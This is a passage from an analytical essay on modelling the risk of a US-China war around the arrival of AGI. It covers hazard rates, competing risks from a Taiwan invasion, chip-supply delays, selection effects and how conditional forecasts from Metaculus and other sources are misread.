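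Other writers now expect faster progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the present acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collects reactions to METR's report, including that of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. It also covers the many sceptics.

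The tails of such a spread can matter more than its middle value. Suppose the window lasts as long as Alexander's gap, with equal odds on six months, 2.5 years, seven years and 15 years as rough stand-ins for the four quarters of his distribution. If *a* is 2, so that shorter windows are much more dangerous, the average chance of war during the window is 21%, compared with 11% for a single four-year window matching his median. The extra risk comes from very short windows. If *a* is 0, the average is 24%, compared with 18% for the four-year window, and the extra risk comes from very long windows.

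### Why the median date is not enough

The same problem affects dates. Take three possible openings for the window, loosely modelled on Alexander's quartiles: a 25% chance of the start of 2028, a 50% chance of the start of 2034 and a 25% chance of the start of 2045. The median is 2034. With the rates from the original example, the chance of war is:

| Forecast ends | Using 2034 only | Averaging over all three dates |
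|---|---|---|
| End of 2030 | 3.1% | 6.0% |
| End of 2040 | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| End of 2050 | 23.0% | 23.4% |

Using only the median roughly halves the estimated risk of war by 2030, because it treats the one-in-four chance of an early window as zero. It overstates the risk by 2040, because it assumes the window will certainly have opened by then. By 2050 the two methods nearly agree, so checking only that year would not reveal the problem.

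### Averaging probabilities instead of rates

Another mistake is to average the hazard rates before converting them to a probability. Suppose a three-year window is equally likely to have a rate of 1% or 30% a year. The chance of war during the window is 3% at the lower rate and 59% at the higher one, so the correct average is 31%. Averaging the rates first gives 15.5% a year, which converts to a 37% chance of war.

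The second method overstates the risk because raising a high rate adds less to the probability of war than raising a low rate by the same amount. The model counts only the first war, and at 30% a year there is a good chance that it has started before the third year begins. Whenever the sum of the yearly rates is uncertain, averaging it first will give too high an answer.

Adding up the yearly rates within one possible future is still correct, because those years follow each other. The mistake arises only when someone averages them across futures that can't all happen.

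The error from averaging first depends on how much the futures differ. In the 2050 example, averaging the sums first gives 22.3% instead of 22.2%, a negligible difference. The error was slightly larger in the earlier illustration based on Cotton-Barratt's tenfold rise or fall. It averaged rates of 0.08% and 8% to get about 4% a year, but the single rate that gives the right probability over three years is 3.8%.

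### Whether early AGI means a fast takeoff

The function f(t, s) covers date and speed together because the simpler method, estimating them separately and multiplying the two probabilities, is correct only if date and speed are independent.

To see how a link between arrival date and takeoff speed could affect the risk, suppose the window is equally likely to open in three years or in 20, and that fast and slow takeoffs are equally likely overall. A fast takeoff keeps the window open for one year at a hazard rate of 45%, and a slow one keeps it open for three years at 5%. These values correspond to an *a* of 2.

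| Link between date and speed | War by end of 2035 | War by end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Early window fast, late window slow | 23.0% | 34.7% |
| None | 17.5% | 34.4% |
| Early window slow, late window fast | 12.0% | 34.1% |

The link between arrival date and takeoff speed makes the risk of war by 2035 nearly twice as high in the top row as in the bottom one. It has almost no effect on the risk by 2050, when every window has closed. The direction of the effect also depends on *a*. If the rate were 5% a year at either speed, the chance of war by 2035 would be 8% if early arrival were linked to fast takeoff, and still 12% if it were linked to slow takeoff.

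The best argument for linking early arrival with fast takeoff is that the same feedback could cause both. If AI speeds up AI research, AGI comes sooner, and the research continues to speed up afterwards. Alexander lists this self-improvement as a reason to expect both an earlier date and a shorter gap, and compute shortages as a reason to expect both a later date and a longer gap. Cotra's extrapolation also depends on the feedback. If AGI hasn't arrived by the 2030s, that may be because the feedback was weak.

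Tadepalli (2026) makes a reasonable case against this in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, pointing out that METR's report is only about automating AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually accept that research may speed up, but they doubt that superhuman researchers could quickly become superhuman at everything else, because that could require slowly collecting data in other fields. If they are right, early automation of AI research would be weak evidence of how long the rest of takeoff lasts.

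Some considerations support the opposite link. Alexander thinks the world may run short of computing power around 2028. If AGI came just before that, the shortage could slow the takeoff that followed. A late arrival could also lead to a fast takeoff. If a pause stopped companies from training new models while chips and ideas accumulated, progress could jump once it ended. Alexander worries that a badly designed pause would create such "overhangs". One forecaster in the comments on *q1 2026 timelines update* expected an early start and a slow finish, with automated coding relatively soon but top-expert AI relatively late.

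A moderate link between early arrival and fast takeoff seems more likely than none. The feedback affects both the date and the speed directly, while the opposite link requires a shortage or a pause to come at the right time. But the evidence comes from steps within AI research, and the link should be much weaker for the step from automated research to superintelligence.

With the AI Futures Project's method, a modeller doesn't need to choose a single number for the link between arrival date and takeoff speed. Each simulation draws a set of assumptions and produces both a date and a takeoff length. In August, Brendan Halstead adjusted the output by hand. He capped some simulated takeoffs at ten, five or two years to allow for faster chip production, and gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum takeoff length of six months to allow for unknown delays. He then reweighted the simulations to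 match his own view of the dates. A modeller could assign a chance of war to each simulation and take the weighted average, which would reflect the link in the simulations, including any errors in it.

### When a rival would feel threatened

None of the published forecasts says when the window opens. The arrival date of minimal AGI is an especially doubtful substitute, because an AI that can think about as well as a typical person might be very useful to an economy without giving its owner any way to defeat a nuclear power. It would also take time to spread, so a rival might reasonably conclude that it had time to catch up. Alexander gives only a 25% chance that AI will do half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90% of them, and a 50% chance that it will do so within ten.

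A government could also feel threatened sooner. If it fears the speed of a competitor's research, the relevant milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which could arrive while AI still fails at many ordinary tasks. Some warning signs are already public. Cotra reports that Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, and she thinks the company has already crossed it.

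Takeoff speed also affects how threatening this looks. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the leading American ones. That gap might hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff but could be decisive in a one-year takeoff. Lifland and colleagues add that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A government that expected such a theft to succeed would have less reason to attack.

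So far the Chinese government doesn't seem to be treating the situation as an emergency. *AI 2027* predicted that by mid-2026 China would consolidate its AI projects and heavily prioritise getting more computing power. The AI Futures Project judged in August that this had not happened, although it said its members weren't experts on China. That judgment came before METR's report, and a government could change its mind quickly.

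The choice of milestone can matter more than disagreements about the date. Suppose minimal AGI has a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it does, the window opens at the start of 2028; otherwise it opens after 2030. The chance of war by the end of 2030 is then 10.6%. If the window instead opens three years after minimal AGI, it is still closed at the end of 2030, and the chance is 3.1%. If rivals react a year in advance, the window in the 65% case opens at the start of 2027. The total is then 10.4%, but most of the risk comes before 2030.

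A modeller should therefore use two distributions, one for the date when some well-defined kind of AI arrives and one for the delay between that date and the opening of the window. The delay is negative if the window opens first. Adding a date drawn from the first distribution to a delay drawn from the second gives one possible value of t.

### Revising the estimate as years pass

Each year without AGI or war is evidence, so the weights should change over time. In the first example, suppose 2030 ends with no war and the window still closed. This rules out the three-year case, which had a weight of 50%, so the other weights double to 50% for a window opening in 2037, 20% for one opening in 2047 and 30% for none by the end of 2050. The chance of war between 2031 and 2050 is then 20.1%, slightly below the 22.2% for the whole period from 2027.

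The chance of war over the next four years would fall from 5.1% to 3.1%, but only because the example has no possible openings between 2030 and 2037. With a smoother distribution, some probability would move to 2031 and 2032, and the near-term risk could stay about the same or rise.

Doubling the remaining weights also assumes that forecasters learned nothing else from the wait. But they would want to know why AGI was late. The AI Futures Project expects its uncertainty to shrink if AGI still looks close, but thinks it could grow if AGI starts to look further away. The remaining probability would then spread over more years, in which computing power and the number of researchers would also grow more slowly. If a lack of chips caused the delay, that would be a reason to expect a slower takeoff too.

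Forecasts can also move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A war forecast that used the late-2029 median would have been outdated within months, even with no change in relations between the great powers.

Peace is also evidence, mostly about the hazard rate. If the window's hazard rate is either 1% or 30% a year, one peaceful year inside the window raises the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 57%. The chance of war in the remaining two years is then 20%, compared with 24% under the original odds.

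If governments hide their fears, outsiders may not know whether the window has opened, so peace also provides a little evidence about the date. Suppose the window had a 50% chance of opening in 2030, nobody can tell whether it did, and no war has occurred by the end of 2032. Peace is somewhat less likely if the window opened, so the probability that it did falls from 50% to 47%. Three years of peace would therefore be weak evidence that no government was alarmed. Information about what leaders believed, or about plans for sabotage and attack, would be far more useful.

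## Wars that come before AGI and change its date

The model so far includes only AGI's effect on the chance of war, but a war could also change the date of AGI. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims and has never ruled out taking by force. A war there could delay AGI by months or by more than a decade, so a modeller has to estimate the dates of war and AGI together.

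### Which comes first

War and AGI are competing risks, meaning that whichever happens first can change the chance of the other. The idea is common in medical statistics, where a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. If both events have constant rates, the chance that war comes first is:

P(war first) = war rate ÷ (war rate + AGI rate)

The formula works because the odds of war arriving rather than AGI are the same in every short interval, so they are also the odds that war comes first overall. With a war rate of 0.8% a year and an AGI rate of 20% a year, the chance that war comes first is 0.8 ÷ 20.8, or 3.8%. If the war rate is 3%, the chance is 13%. With an AGI rate of only 5% a year, the two chances would be 14% and 38%.

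These figures have no deadline. To get the chance that war comes first and also starts within a given number of years, multiply by the chance that at least one of the two events has happened by then:

1 − exp(−[war rate + AGI rate] × years)

If the annual rate is 3% for war and 20% for AGI, the chance of a war before AGI in the four years to the end of 2030 is 7.8%. If the rate of war stays at 3% after AGI arrives, the chance of a war at any point in those years is 11.3%. The second figure is higher because it includes wars that start after AGI arrives.

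If the model counts only the first great-power war, the effect of war on AGI's arrival doesn't change the total chance of war, because any delay the war causes comes after it has started. The model should therefore use peacetime arrival dates for AGI, so Alexander's forecast, which assumes no nuclear war, is a better input than it first seemed. Dates that already allow for wartime delays would start the transition window too late in histories that stay peaceful.

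The effect does matter if China invades Taiwan and the United States stays out. That would not be a great-power war, but it could cut off the chips and postpone the window. In the earlier example, postponing the window from the start of 2030 to 2031 or later more than halves the chance of a great-power war by the end of 2030. But an invasion would also bring American and Chinese forces much closer to fighting, which could easily cancel that reduction.

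### The chance of a war over Taiwan before AGI

AI forecasts rarely allow for a war before AGI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the AI Futures Project for not mentioning one in its overall forecasts. It also criticises a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan only in 2034, and only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. But China has motives unrelated to AI. President Xi Jinping, who is in his seventies, may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime, and slower growth and an ageing population could make the next few years look like China's best opportunity. War could therefore come before either the Chinese or the American government takes AGI seriously.

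When the post appeared, no later than April 2026, the prediction market Manifold gave about a 22% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post said the 22% might be a bit high. By May 2026, Manifold's market *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* was at 32%. Manifold's traders bet play money, so they lose little if they are wrong.

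American officials now think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi told his forces to be ready by 2027, but an anti-corruption campaign has disrupted their preparations and left a military commission with only two active members, including Xi, down from seven. Beijing also wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, likewise argues that talk of a 2027 deadline exaggerates the danger. But the American officials think the risk could rise from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins a fourth consecutive term.

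The post's two figures imply a 19% chance of an invasion in 2028 or 2029 if none happens before 2028. Cutting the 2027 figure to 5% and keeping the 19% gives a 23% chance of an invasion before 2030. With those numbers, the chance of an invasion before both AGI and 2030 is 17% if AGI arrives at a rate of 20% a year, and 11% if the rate is 50%.

This weakens the post's argument for anyone who expects AGI soon. The post originally said the *AI 2027* forecasters expected takeoff in the 2030s. After Kokotajlo commented that this was misleading, the author changed the wording to "some of the forecasters". The author also conceded that the argument matters less to people who are confident that superintelligence will be well on its way before 2030. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved earlier since the post appeared, so its forecasters now have less reason to worry about the omission.

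Whether a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would become a great-power war depends on the American response. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) cites six superforecasters who were asked in July 2021 how likely the United States would be to try to sink Chinese ships if China invaded. Their median answer was 75%. Multiplying the 17% and 11% by that figure gives 13% and 8%, far above the 2.4% that the background rate of 0.8% a year gives over three years. Either the market's odds are too high or the yearly risk before AGI is much higher than the historical record suggests. The 75% may also be out of date. President Trump has held back a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan, calling it a "negotiating chip", and American voters have become more hostile to military action abroad.

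### What losing Taiwan's chips would do

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that Taiwan had 92% of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing in 2019. Nearly all of it belonged to TSMC. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman at the time of their paper, warned that an invader could not operate the factories because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, spare parts and software. Taiwan, the United States or China might also sabotage the factories. Even if China took the island without bloodshed and kept production going, the chips might no longer reach American AI companies.

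Estimates of how long the disruption would last vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction that the world's microprocessor production would fall to early-2000s levels for "perhaps 15 years". A commenter expected a smaller slowdown than a 2022 report had suggested, partly because TSMC now has a working factory in Arizona.

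A 20-month disruption to chip supplies could delay AGI by more or less than 20 months, depending on how much more computing power AGI requires. Suppose the leading company's computing power normally grows 3.4-fold a year, and a war cuts this to 1.5-fold. If AGI requires ten times the company's present computing power, it would arrive in 1.9 years without the war and 5.7 years with it, a delay of nearly four years. If AGI requires only twice as much, the delay is about 14 months. If the company already has enough, losing Taiwan's factories might not delay AGI at all.

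The 3.4 comes from the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* uses that forecast to compare the scenario's leading American and Chinese companies. The American company had about nine times as much computing power in May 2025, but the Chinese company's computing power grows faster, increasing fivefold each year. If both trends continued, the two companies would have equal computing power in January 2031.

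A war could bring that date forward or postpone it. If American growth fell to 1.5 times a year and Chinese growth to three times from the start of 2028, the Chinese companies would catch up with the American ones around September 2029. But according to the LessWrong post, China also depends on foreign chips, and the United States would almost certainly stop selling them to it during a war. The United States would still have Intel and the factory in Arizona, so it might keep much of its lead. China could also gain without a full-scale war by using a blockade to force a settlement that gave it better access to Taiwanese chips.

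The gap in AI between the United States and China would affect the risk of a second war. If the two countries were nearly equal, any American monopoly on AGI would be shorter, and in the earlier example a shorter monopoly made war during it less likely. That might not hold after a war over Taiwan, because the two countries would be far more hostile to each other.

AI companies would lose more than chips. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario in which a war over Taiwan joins the wars in Ukraine and Iran. One commenter expects that a halt to US-China trade could cause an economic crisis that slows AI in both countries, and that attacks on their power grids would delay it further. If so, neither country would get much closer to AGI until the fighting stopped.

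### A forecast that included war

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included war in their forecast of transformative AGI, which they define as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied the probabilities of ten things they thought had to happen, each estimated assuming the earlier ones had happened, and got a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043. One of the ten was avoiding a delay from war, to which they gave 70%.

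They first estimated a 10% chance of a nuclear war between great powers and a 70% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past 2042, for a 7% chance of both. Their final estimate also covered an invasion of Taiwan and other severe wars. They put the chance of a severe war at 40% and the chance that it would cause a long enough delay at 75%, for a 30% chance that war delays transformative AGI past 2042.

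The 40% applies to a world already on course for transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that progress towards AGI would make war more likely, because rivals would fear losing power, so their figure includes AI's effect on war as well as war's effect on AI. Without AI's effect on war, they leaned towards about 30% for an invasion of Taiwan and 10% for a global war. If those two risks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 37%, so the increase they attribute to AI may be only about three percentage points.

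Allyn-Feuer and Sanders relied heavily on forecasts about Taiwan, which they extended to 15 years to get a 36% to 71% chance of conflict. The lower end comes from six superforecasters, who in July 2021 gave a 14% chance of a conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years. Those five years have passed without one, which is only slight evidence that 14% was too high. The upper end is much less reliable. It comes from yearly polls in which about 8% of international relations experts predicted a military conflict within a year. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried treating that share as a probability, but the chance of conflict could be higher or lower than 8%, depending on how confident all the experts were.

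The 75% chance of a long enough delay has held up less well. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2030, a 20-month delay would still leave it about a decade ahead of the 2043 deadline. Only something like the 15-year collapse in chip production would push it past 2042. Someone who accepts the 40% chance of war but expects AGI within a few years should therefore put the chance that war delays it past 2042 well below 30%. Removing war from the calculation raises the overall forecast only from 0.4% to about 0.6%, so war contributed little to how low it was.

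### Whether war could bring AGI forward

Governments spend heavily on technology during wars. The Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in about three years, and a government at war might give AI companies similar priority, merge them into one project and drop rules that slow them down. *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* is a thinly traded Manifold market on whether this boost would outweigh the damage to chip supplies. In December 2025 traders gave an 18% chance that it would. The market resolves according to changes in Metaculus forecasts of AGI, and all bets are cancelled if no war happens.

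One trader argued that the war would probably be too short for military research to make up for the loss of chips. That seems right if China gets the short war it wants. A US official told Reuters that China is believed to have learned from the wars in Ukraine and Iran that it must move quickly and avoid a long conflict. But a short war could still lead to years of hostility, with both sides keeping military budgets high after chip production had recovered.

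Wartime spending would do the most to speed up AGI if AGI were already close, because companies would then need to use their existing chips better more than they would need new ones. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn that the armed forces might want those chips for other purposes.

A model should include both the chance that a war speeds up AGI and the chance that it delays it. Suppose there is an 18% chance that a war brings AGI forward by a year and an 82% chance that it delays AGI by 20 months. The average effect is a delay of 14 months. If the chance of the 20-month delay falls to 72% and the other 10% goes to a 15-year delay caused by a collapse in chip production, the average rises to 30 months. In this example, the rare collapse affects the average more than whether military spending speeds up AGI.

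### Why early AGI can look safer than it is

When war delays AGI, an early arrival becomes evidence that there was no war. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a great-power war by the end of 2032. AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by then without a war but only a 20% chance with one. Suppose also that AGI has no effect on the chance of war. These invented inputs give the following numbers of histories out of 1,000:

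| | AGI by 2032 | No AGI by 2032 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War by 2032 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| No war by 2032 | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | 1,000 |

If AGI arrives by 2032, the chance of war is 20 ÷ 560, or 3.6%. If it doesn't, the chance is 80 ÷ 440, or 18%. The difference is a selection effect. War delays AGI, so most of the histories with a war end up in the group without AGI by 2032. The two percentages therefore aren't evidence that AGI prevents war.

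It can hide a real danger that AGI causes war. Suppose AGI starts a war before the end of 2032 in 5% of the 540 histories that would otherwise have had AGI and peace. That adds 27 wars and raises the total chance of war from 10% to 12.7%. But the chance of war if AGI arrives by 2032 is still only 8.4%, less than half the 18% for histories in which it doesn't. AGI would have to start wars in more than 15% of those 540 histories before an early arrival looked more dangerous than a late one.

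The bias can also go the other way if tension between the United States and China makes both war and early AGI more likely. Suppose tension is equally likely to be high or low. When it is high, the chance of war is 15% and the chance of AGI is 80%, because both governments spend more on AI. When it is low, the chance of war is 5% and the chance of AGI is 40%. Even if war and AGI have no effect on each other, the chance of war is 11.7% in histories with AGI and 7.5% in histories without it.

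### Learning that AGI came early and making it come early

In the table's example, learning that AGI had arrived by 2032 would lower the chance of war from 10% to 3.6%, because its arrival would be evidence that no war had delayed it. If a government made AGI arrive by 2032, for example by paying for more research, the chance of war would stay at 10%, because AGI has no effect on war in that example.

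The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(war | AGI) is the chance of war for someone who learns that AGI arrived, here 3.6%. P(war | do(AGI)) is the chance of war if someone makes AGI arrive and leaves everything else alone, here 10%. Conditional forecasting questions are usually about the first, but a government choosing a policy needs the second.

The same distinction applies to policies that delay AI. If governments delayed AGI past 2032 by a method that had no effect on relations between them, the chance of war would stay at 10%. The chance is 18% in histories without AGI, but most of the extra risk comes from histories in which the war itself caused the delay, so a pause would not necessarily raise the risk to 18%.

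How delaying AGI would affect the risk of war depends on the method, because policies that delay it by the same amount can affect US-China relations very differently. A pause that both countries agreed to might reduce tension. Export controls on chips could make China less reluctant to start a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, since it would already have lost access to much of what they make. Sabotage could start a war directly.

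Delaying AGI gives war more time to happen first, but doesn't necessarily change the total risk of war. With a war rate of 3% a year, halving the AGI rate from 20% to 10% a year raises the chance that war comes first from 13% to 23%. This competing-risks effect can make delay look worse than it is. If the war rate stays at 3% before and after AGI, the chance of a war in the next ten years is 26% either way. Whether delay changes the total risk depends, as before, on the window and aftermath rates.

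Policymakers could still reasonably worry about war coming before AGI, even if the total number of wars stayed the same. According to the LessWrong post, if leaders first took AGI seriously during a war, there would probably be attacks on chip factories and data centres, secret government projects and little room for safety research or cooperation. A country that got AGI under those conditions might be more willing to use it against its enemy.

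A modeller can separate a policy's effect on the number of wars from the selection effect by simulating each history twice, with and without the policy, and keeping every other random draw the same. The difference between the two runs is the policy's effect. Comparing histories with early and late AGI would mix that effect with the delays that war causes.

Nobody can rerun history to test how AGI's timing affects the risk of war, but some delays would be better evidence than others. If an unexpected technical problem delayed AGI, the delay would have no obvious connection with war, so the peace or conflict that followed would more fairly reflect the effect of timing. A delay that followed an invasion of Taiwan would be almost no evidence, because the war could have caused the delay.

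## Conditional and unconditional war figures and how they are confused

An 8% "risk of war with AGI" could mean several things. It could be the chance of war if AGI arrives by some date, the chance that AGI arrives and a war breaks out, or the chance of war by that date whatever happens with AI. It could also be the chance of war in the first few years after AGI, or the extra risk that AI causes. Someone with consistent beliefs could give a different number for each.

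### One set of beliefs, five figures

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will arrive from 2027 through 2035. The forecaster puts the chance of a great-power war in those nine years at 8% if AGI arrives and 4% if it doesn't. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 possible histories, 700 have AGI, and 56 of those have a war. The other 300 have no AGI, and 12 of those have a war.

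| Figure | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Chance of war by the end of 2035 if AGI arrives by then | 56 ÷ 700 = 8% |
| Joint | Chance of both AGI and war by the end of 2035 | 56 ÷ 1,000 = 5.6% |
| Unconditional | Chance of war by the end of 2035, with or without AGI | 68 ÷ 1,000 = 6.8% |
| War soon after AGI | Chance of war within five years after AGI, if AGI arrives by the end of 2035 | 7%, with the extra assumptions below |
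| War caused by AI | Increase in the chance of war by the end of 2035 because of AI | 2.8 percentage points, with the extra assumptions below |

The unconditional figure is the average of the 8% and the 4%, weighted by the chance of AGI:

0.7 × 8% + 0.3 × 4% = 6.8%

The first term alone gives 5.6%, the joint probability of AGI and war. Readers can easily mistake this for the total risk of war, which assumes there would be no war without AGI. Someone who then takes the 5.6% for a conditional figure might multiply it by 70% again and get a meaningless figure of 3.9%.

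Calculating the chance of war within five years after AGI requires more information, because either event could come first in the 56 histories that have both. Suppose the war comes before AGI in 16 of them and more than five years after it in another five. That leaves 35 wars within five years after AGI. But if AGI arrives in 2034, the five years run until 2039, so some wars that start after 2035 also count. If there are 14 of those, the total is 49 out of 700, or 7%.

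The risk that AI causes is harder to estimate because it depends on how many wars would have happened without AI. If the histories with AGI would otherwise have had the same 4% risk as the rest, they would have had 28 wars instead of 56, so AI added 28 wars across the 1,000 histories, or 2.8 percentage points. But those histories might have been more dangerous anyway, as in the earlier example of US-China tension. If their risk without AI would have been 6%, AI added only 14 wars.

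The 2.8 points are also a net figure. If AI caused 40 wars and prevented 12 others, the total would be the same. Some of the wars AI causes could be among the 12 wars that occur in histories without AGI, because a state might attack a rival's project and stop it from succeeding. A forecast of war "if AGI arrives" would leave those wars out, even though fear of AGI started them.

The chance of AGI given a war is different from the chance of war given AGI. AGI arrives in 56 of the 68 histories with a war, so the chance of AGI given a war is 82%. This figure is high mostly because the overall chance of AGI is 70%. If AGI had no connection with war, the figure would still be 70%.

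### What happens when forecasts of AGI change

The conditional figure can stay the same while the other figures change. In the table, the 8% and the 4% are fixed, and only the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2035 varies.

| Chance of AGI | Conditional | Joint | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 70% | 8% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| 95% | 8% | 7.6% | 7.8% |

For someone who is almost sure that AGI will arrive in the period, the conditional, joint and unconditional figures are nearly equal, and confusing them does little harm. For someone who gives AGI a 20% chance, the conditional figure is five times the joint one. News that AGI is closer also raises the joint figure much more than the unconditional one. If the chance of AGI goes from 20% to 95%, the joint figure rises almost fivefold, although AGI is no more dangerous than before and the unconditional figure rises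 by only three percentage points.

A conditional figure on its own is a poor guide to the overall risk. If we know only the 70% chance of AGI and the 8% chance of war given AGI, the unconditional chance of war could be anything from 5.6%, if war is impossible without AGI, to 35.6%, if war is certain without it. A more reasonable range of 1% to 10% for the risk without AGI narrows this to between 5.9% and 8.6%. But a forecaster who publishes the 8% without the 4% leaves the reader to guess the risk without AGI.

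Clare's 30% before 2050 is an unconditional figure, so it should be compared with an average like the 6.8%, extended to the same date.

### Metaculus' forecast of a world war after AGI

Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series of 33 questions that opened in July 2024, includes *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* In late 2024, that question had 36 forecasters, with a median of 10% and a mean of 13.5%. The mean was higher because some people gave much larger probabilities than the rest. By December, there were 37 forecasters, and Metaculus showed the same median with a range of 3% to 20%. In November 2025, the forecast was 8%, apparently from 60 people.

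The median may have fallen from 10% to 8% without anyone becoming less worried, because about 23 people joined between the two dates and they may have been more optimistic than the original group.

The 8% figure for the world war question is conditional on AGI arriving and not causing human extinction. Metaculus applies the extinction condition to every question in the series unless the question indicates otherwise. When Metaculus lists the world war question beside others in the series, it shows only the title and "8% chance", so a reader of that list sees the condition about AGI but not the one about extinction.

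The missing condition could matter a lot. If AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, and a world war happens in 30% of those futures and 8% of the others, the overall chance of a world war after AGI is 10.2%. In *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, the organiser who announced the series put "p(doom)", roughly the chance that AI leads to extinction or something comparable, at around 60%. Someone with that view would think the 8% applied to fewer than half of the futures with AGI.

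If AGI arrives after the start of 2031, *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) will close before five full years have passed. The question closes and resolves on 1 January 2036, and the whole series ends a day later. In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. That median is less than two months before the start of 2031, so there was almost an even chance that AGI would come too late.

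Metaculus would then have to extend the questions or cancel them, and the choice affects what a forecaster should answer. Suppose the chance of a world war within five years is 12% if AGI arrives by the start of 2031 and 5% if it arrives later, and that the two cases are equally likely. If Metaculus extends the question, the right answer is 8.5%. If it cancels the question when AGI arrives later, the right answer is 12%, because only the early arrivals count.

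The dates also depend on the definition of AGI. Metaculus users expect a "weakly general" AI system in September 2027, more than three years before a general one. Five years after the weaker system would be September 2032. In a separate forecast, they expect superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI, which would be January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Medians from separate questions don't have to be consistent, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for the date of general AI. But a reader who assumes a different definition of AGI from the forecaster's could easily be wrong by several years about when the danger begins.

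### Why the 8% cannot be compared with a forecast for 2050

In September 2026, Metaculus' forecast of a world war before 2050 was 22%. This forecast and the 8% cover different lengths of time, so comparing them does not show that AGI makes the world safer or that most of the risk has nothing to do with AGI.

Converting them to yearly rates only partly solves the problem. The 22% is equivalent to about 1.1% a year. The rate for the 8% depends on whether a war before AGI counts, and the words "will there have been" would normally include one. If it counts and AGI arrives in November 2030, a forecast made in November 2025 covers ten years, and the rate is 0.8% a year. If only the five years after AGI count, the rate is 1.7% a year. The 8% therefore implies a lower yearly rate than the 2050 forecast on the first reading and a higher one on the second.

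Whether earlier wars count also determines how much the answer depends on AGI's arrival date. Take the rates from the original example: 0.8% a year before AGI, 5% a year for three years from its arrival and 0.4% a year afterwards. If peace lasts until AGI arrives, the chance of war in the next five years is 14.6%, whatever the date. If earlier wars count too, the figures are:

| AGI arrives | War at any time from now until five years after AGI |
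|---|---|
| In 3 years | 16.6% |
| In 10 years | 21.2% |
| In 20 years | 27.2% |

With the earlier weights for different arrival dates, the same rates gave an unconditional 22.2% probability of war by the end of 2050. So a modeller could publish 14.6% for the five years after AGI and 22.2% for the period to 2050 without contradiction. The 14.6% is lower, even though AGI is the most dangerous event in the model, because it covers only five years.

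Two five-year forecasts may cover different years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) presents forecasts by a team of Metaculus' Pro Forecasters on US-China tensions, the use of nuclear weapons and the integration of AI into nuclear command systems. Most of the questions cover about five years, from October 2024 to late 2029. If AGI arrives in November 2030, that period ends before the five years after AGI begin.

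Forecasts with the same condition and the same deadline are easier to compare. In *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?*, will_aldred (2024) asked about a possible cause of war, and the forecast in October 2025 was 30%. Given the 8% forecast for a world war, the chance of one if deterrence failed would be at most 8 ÷ 30, or 27%. The two forecasts therefore imply that there would probably be no world war even if deterrence failed. That could happen if one state became so strong that no other dared to fight it. But only 34 people answered the deterrence question, and they may not be the same people who answered the one about war.

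### How forecasters produce conditional figures

The Metaculus series covers only futures in which AGI arrives. A better method is to ask each forecaster for four numbers: the chance of AGI, the chance of war if AGI arrives, the chance of war if it doesn't, and the overall chance of war. The overall chance should equal the average of the two conditional chances, weighted by how likely AGI is. Someone who gives 8% with AGI and 4% without it, but 10% overall, has made a mistake, because an average can't be higher than both numbers.

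Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used a more elaborate approach to try to find out which events in the next few decades would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). The researchers counted extinction as a population below 5,000, with AI as a proximate cause.

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person estimated the chance of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would significantly change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with definite yes-or-no criteria. Eight forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters and one with a comparable record, estimated the chance of each event and how their estimate of extinction risk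 would change if it happened or didn't.

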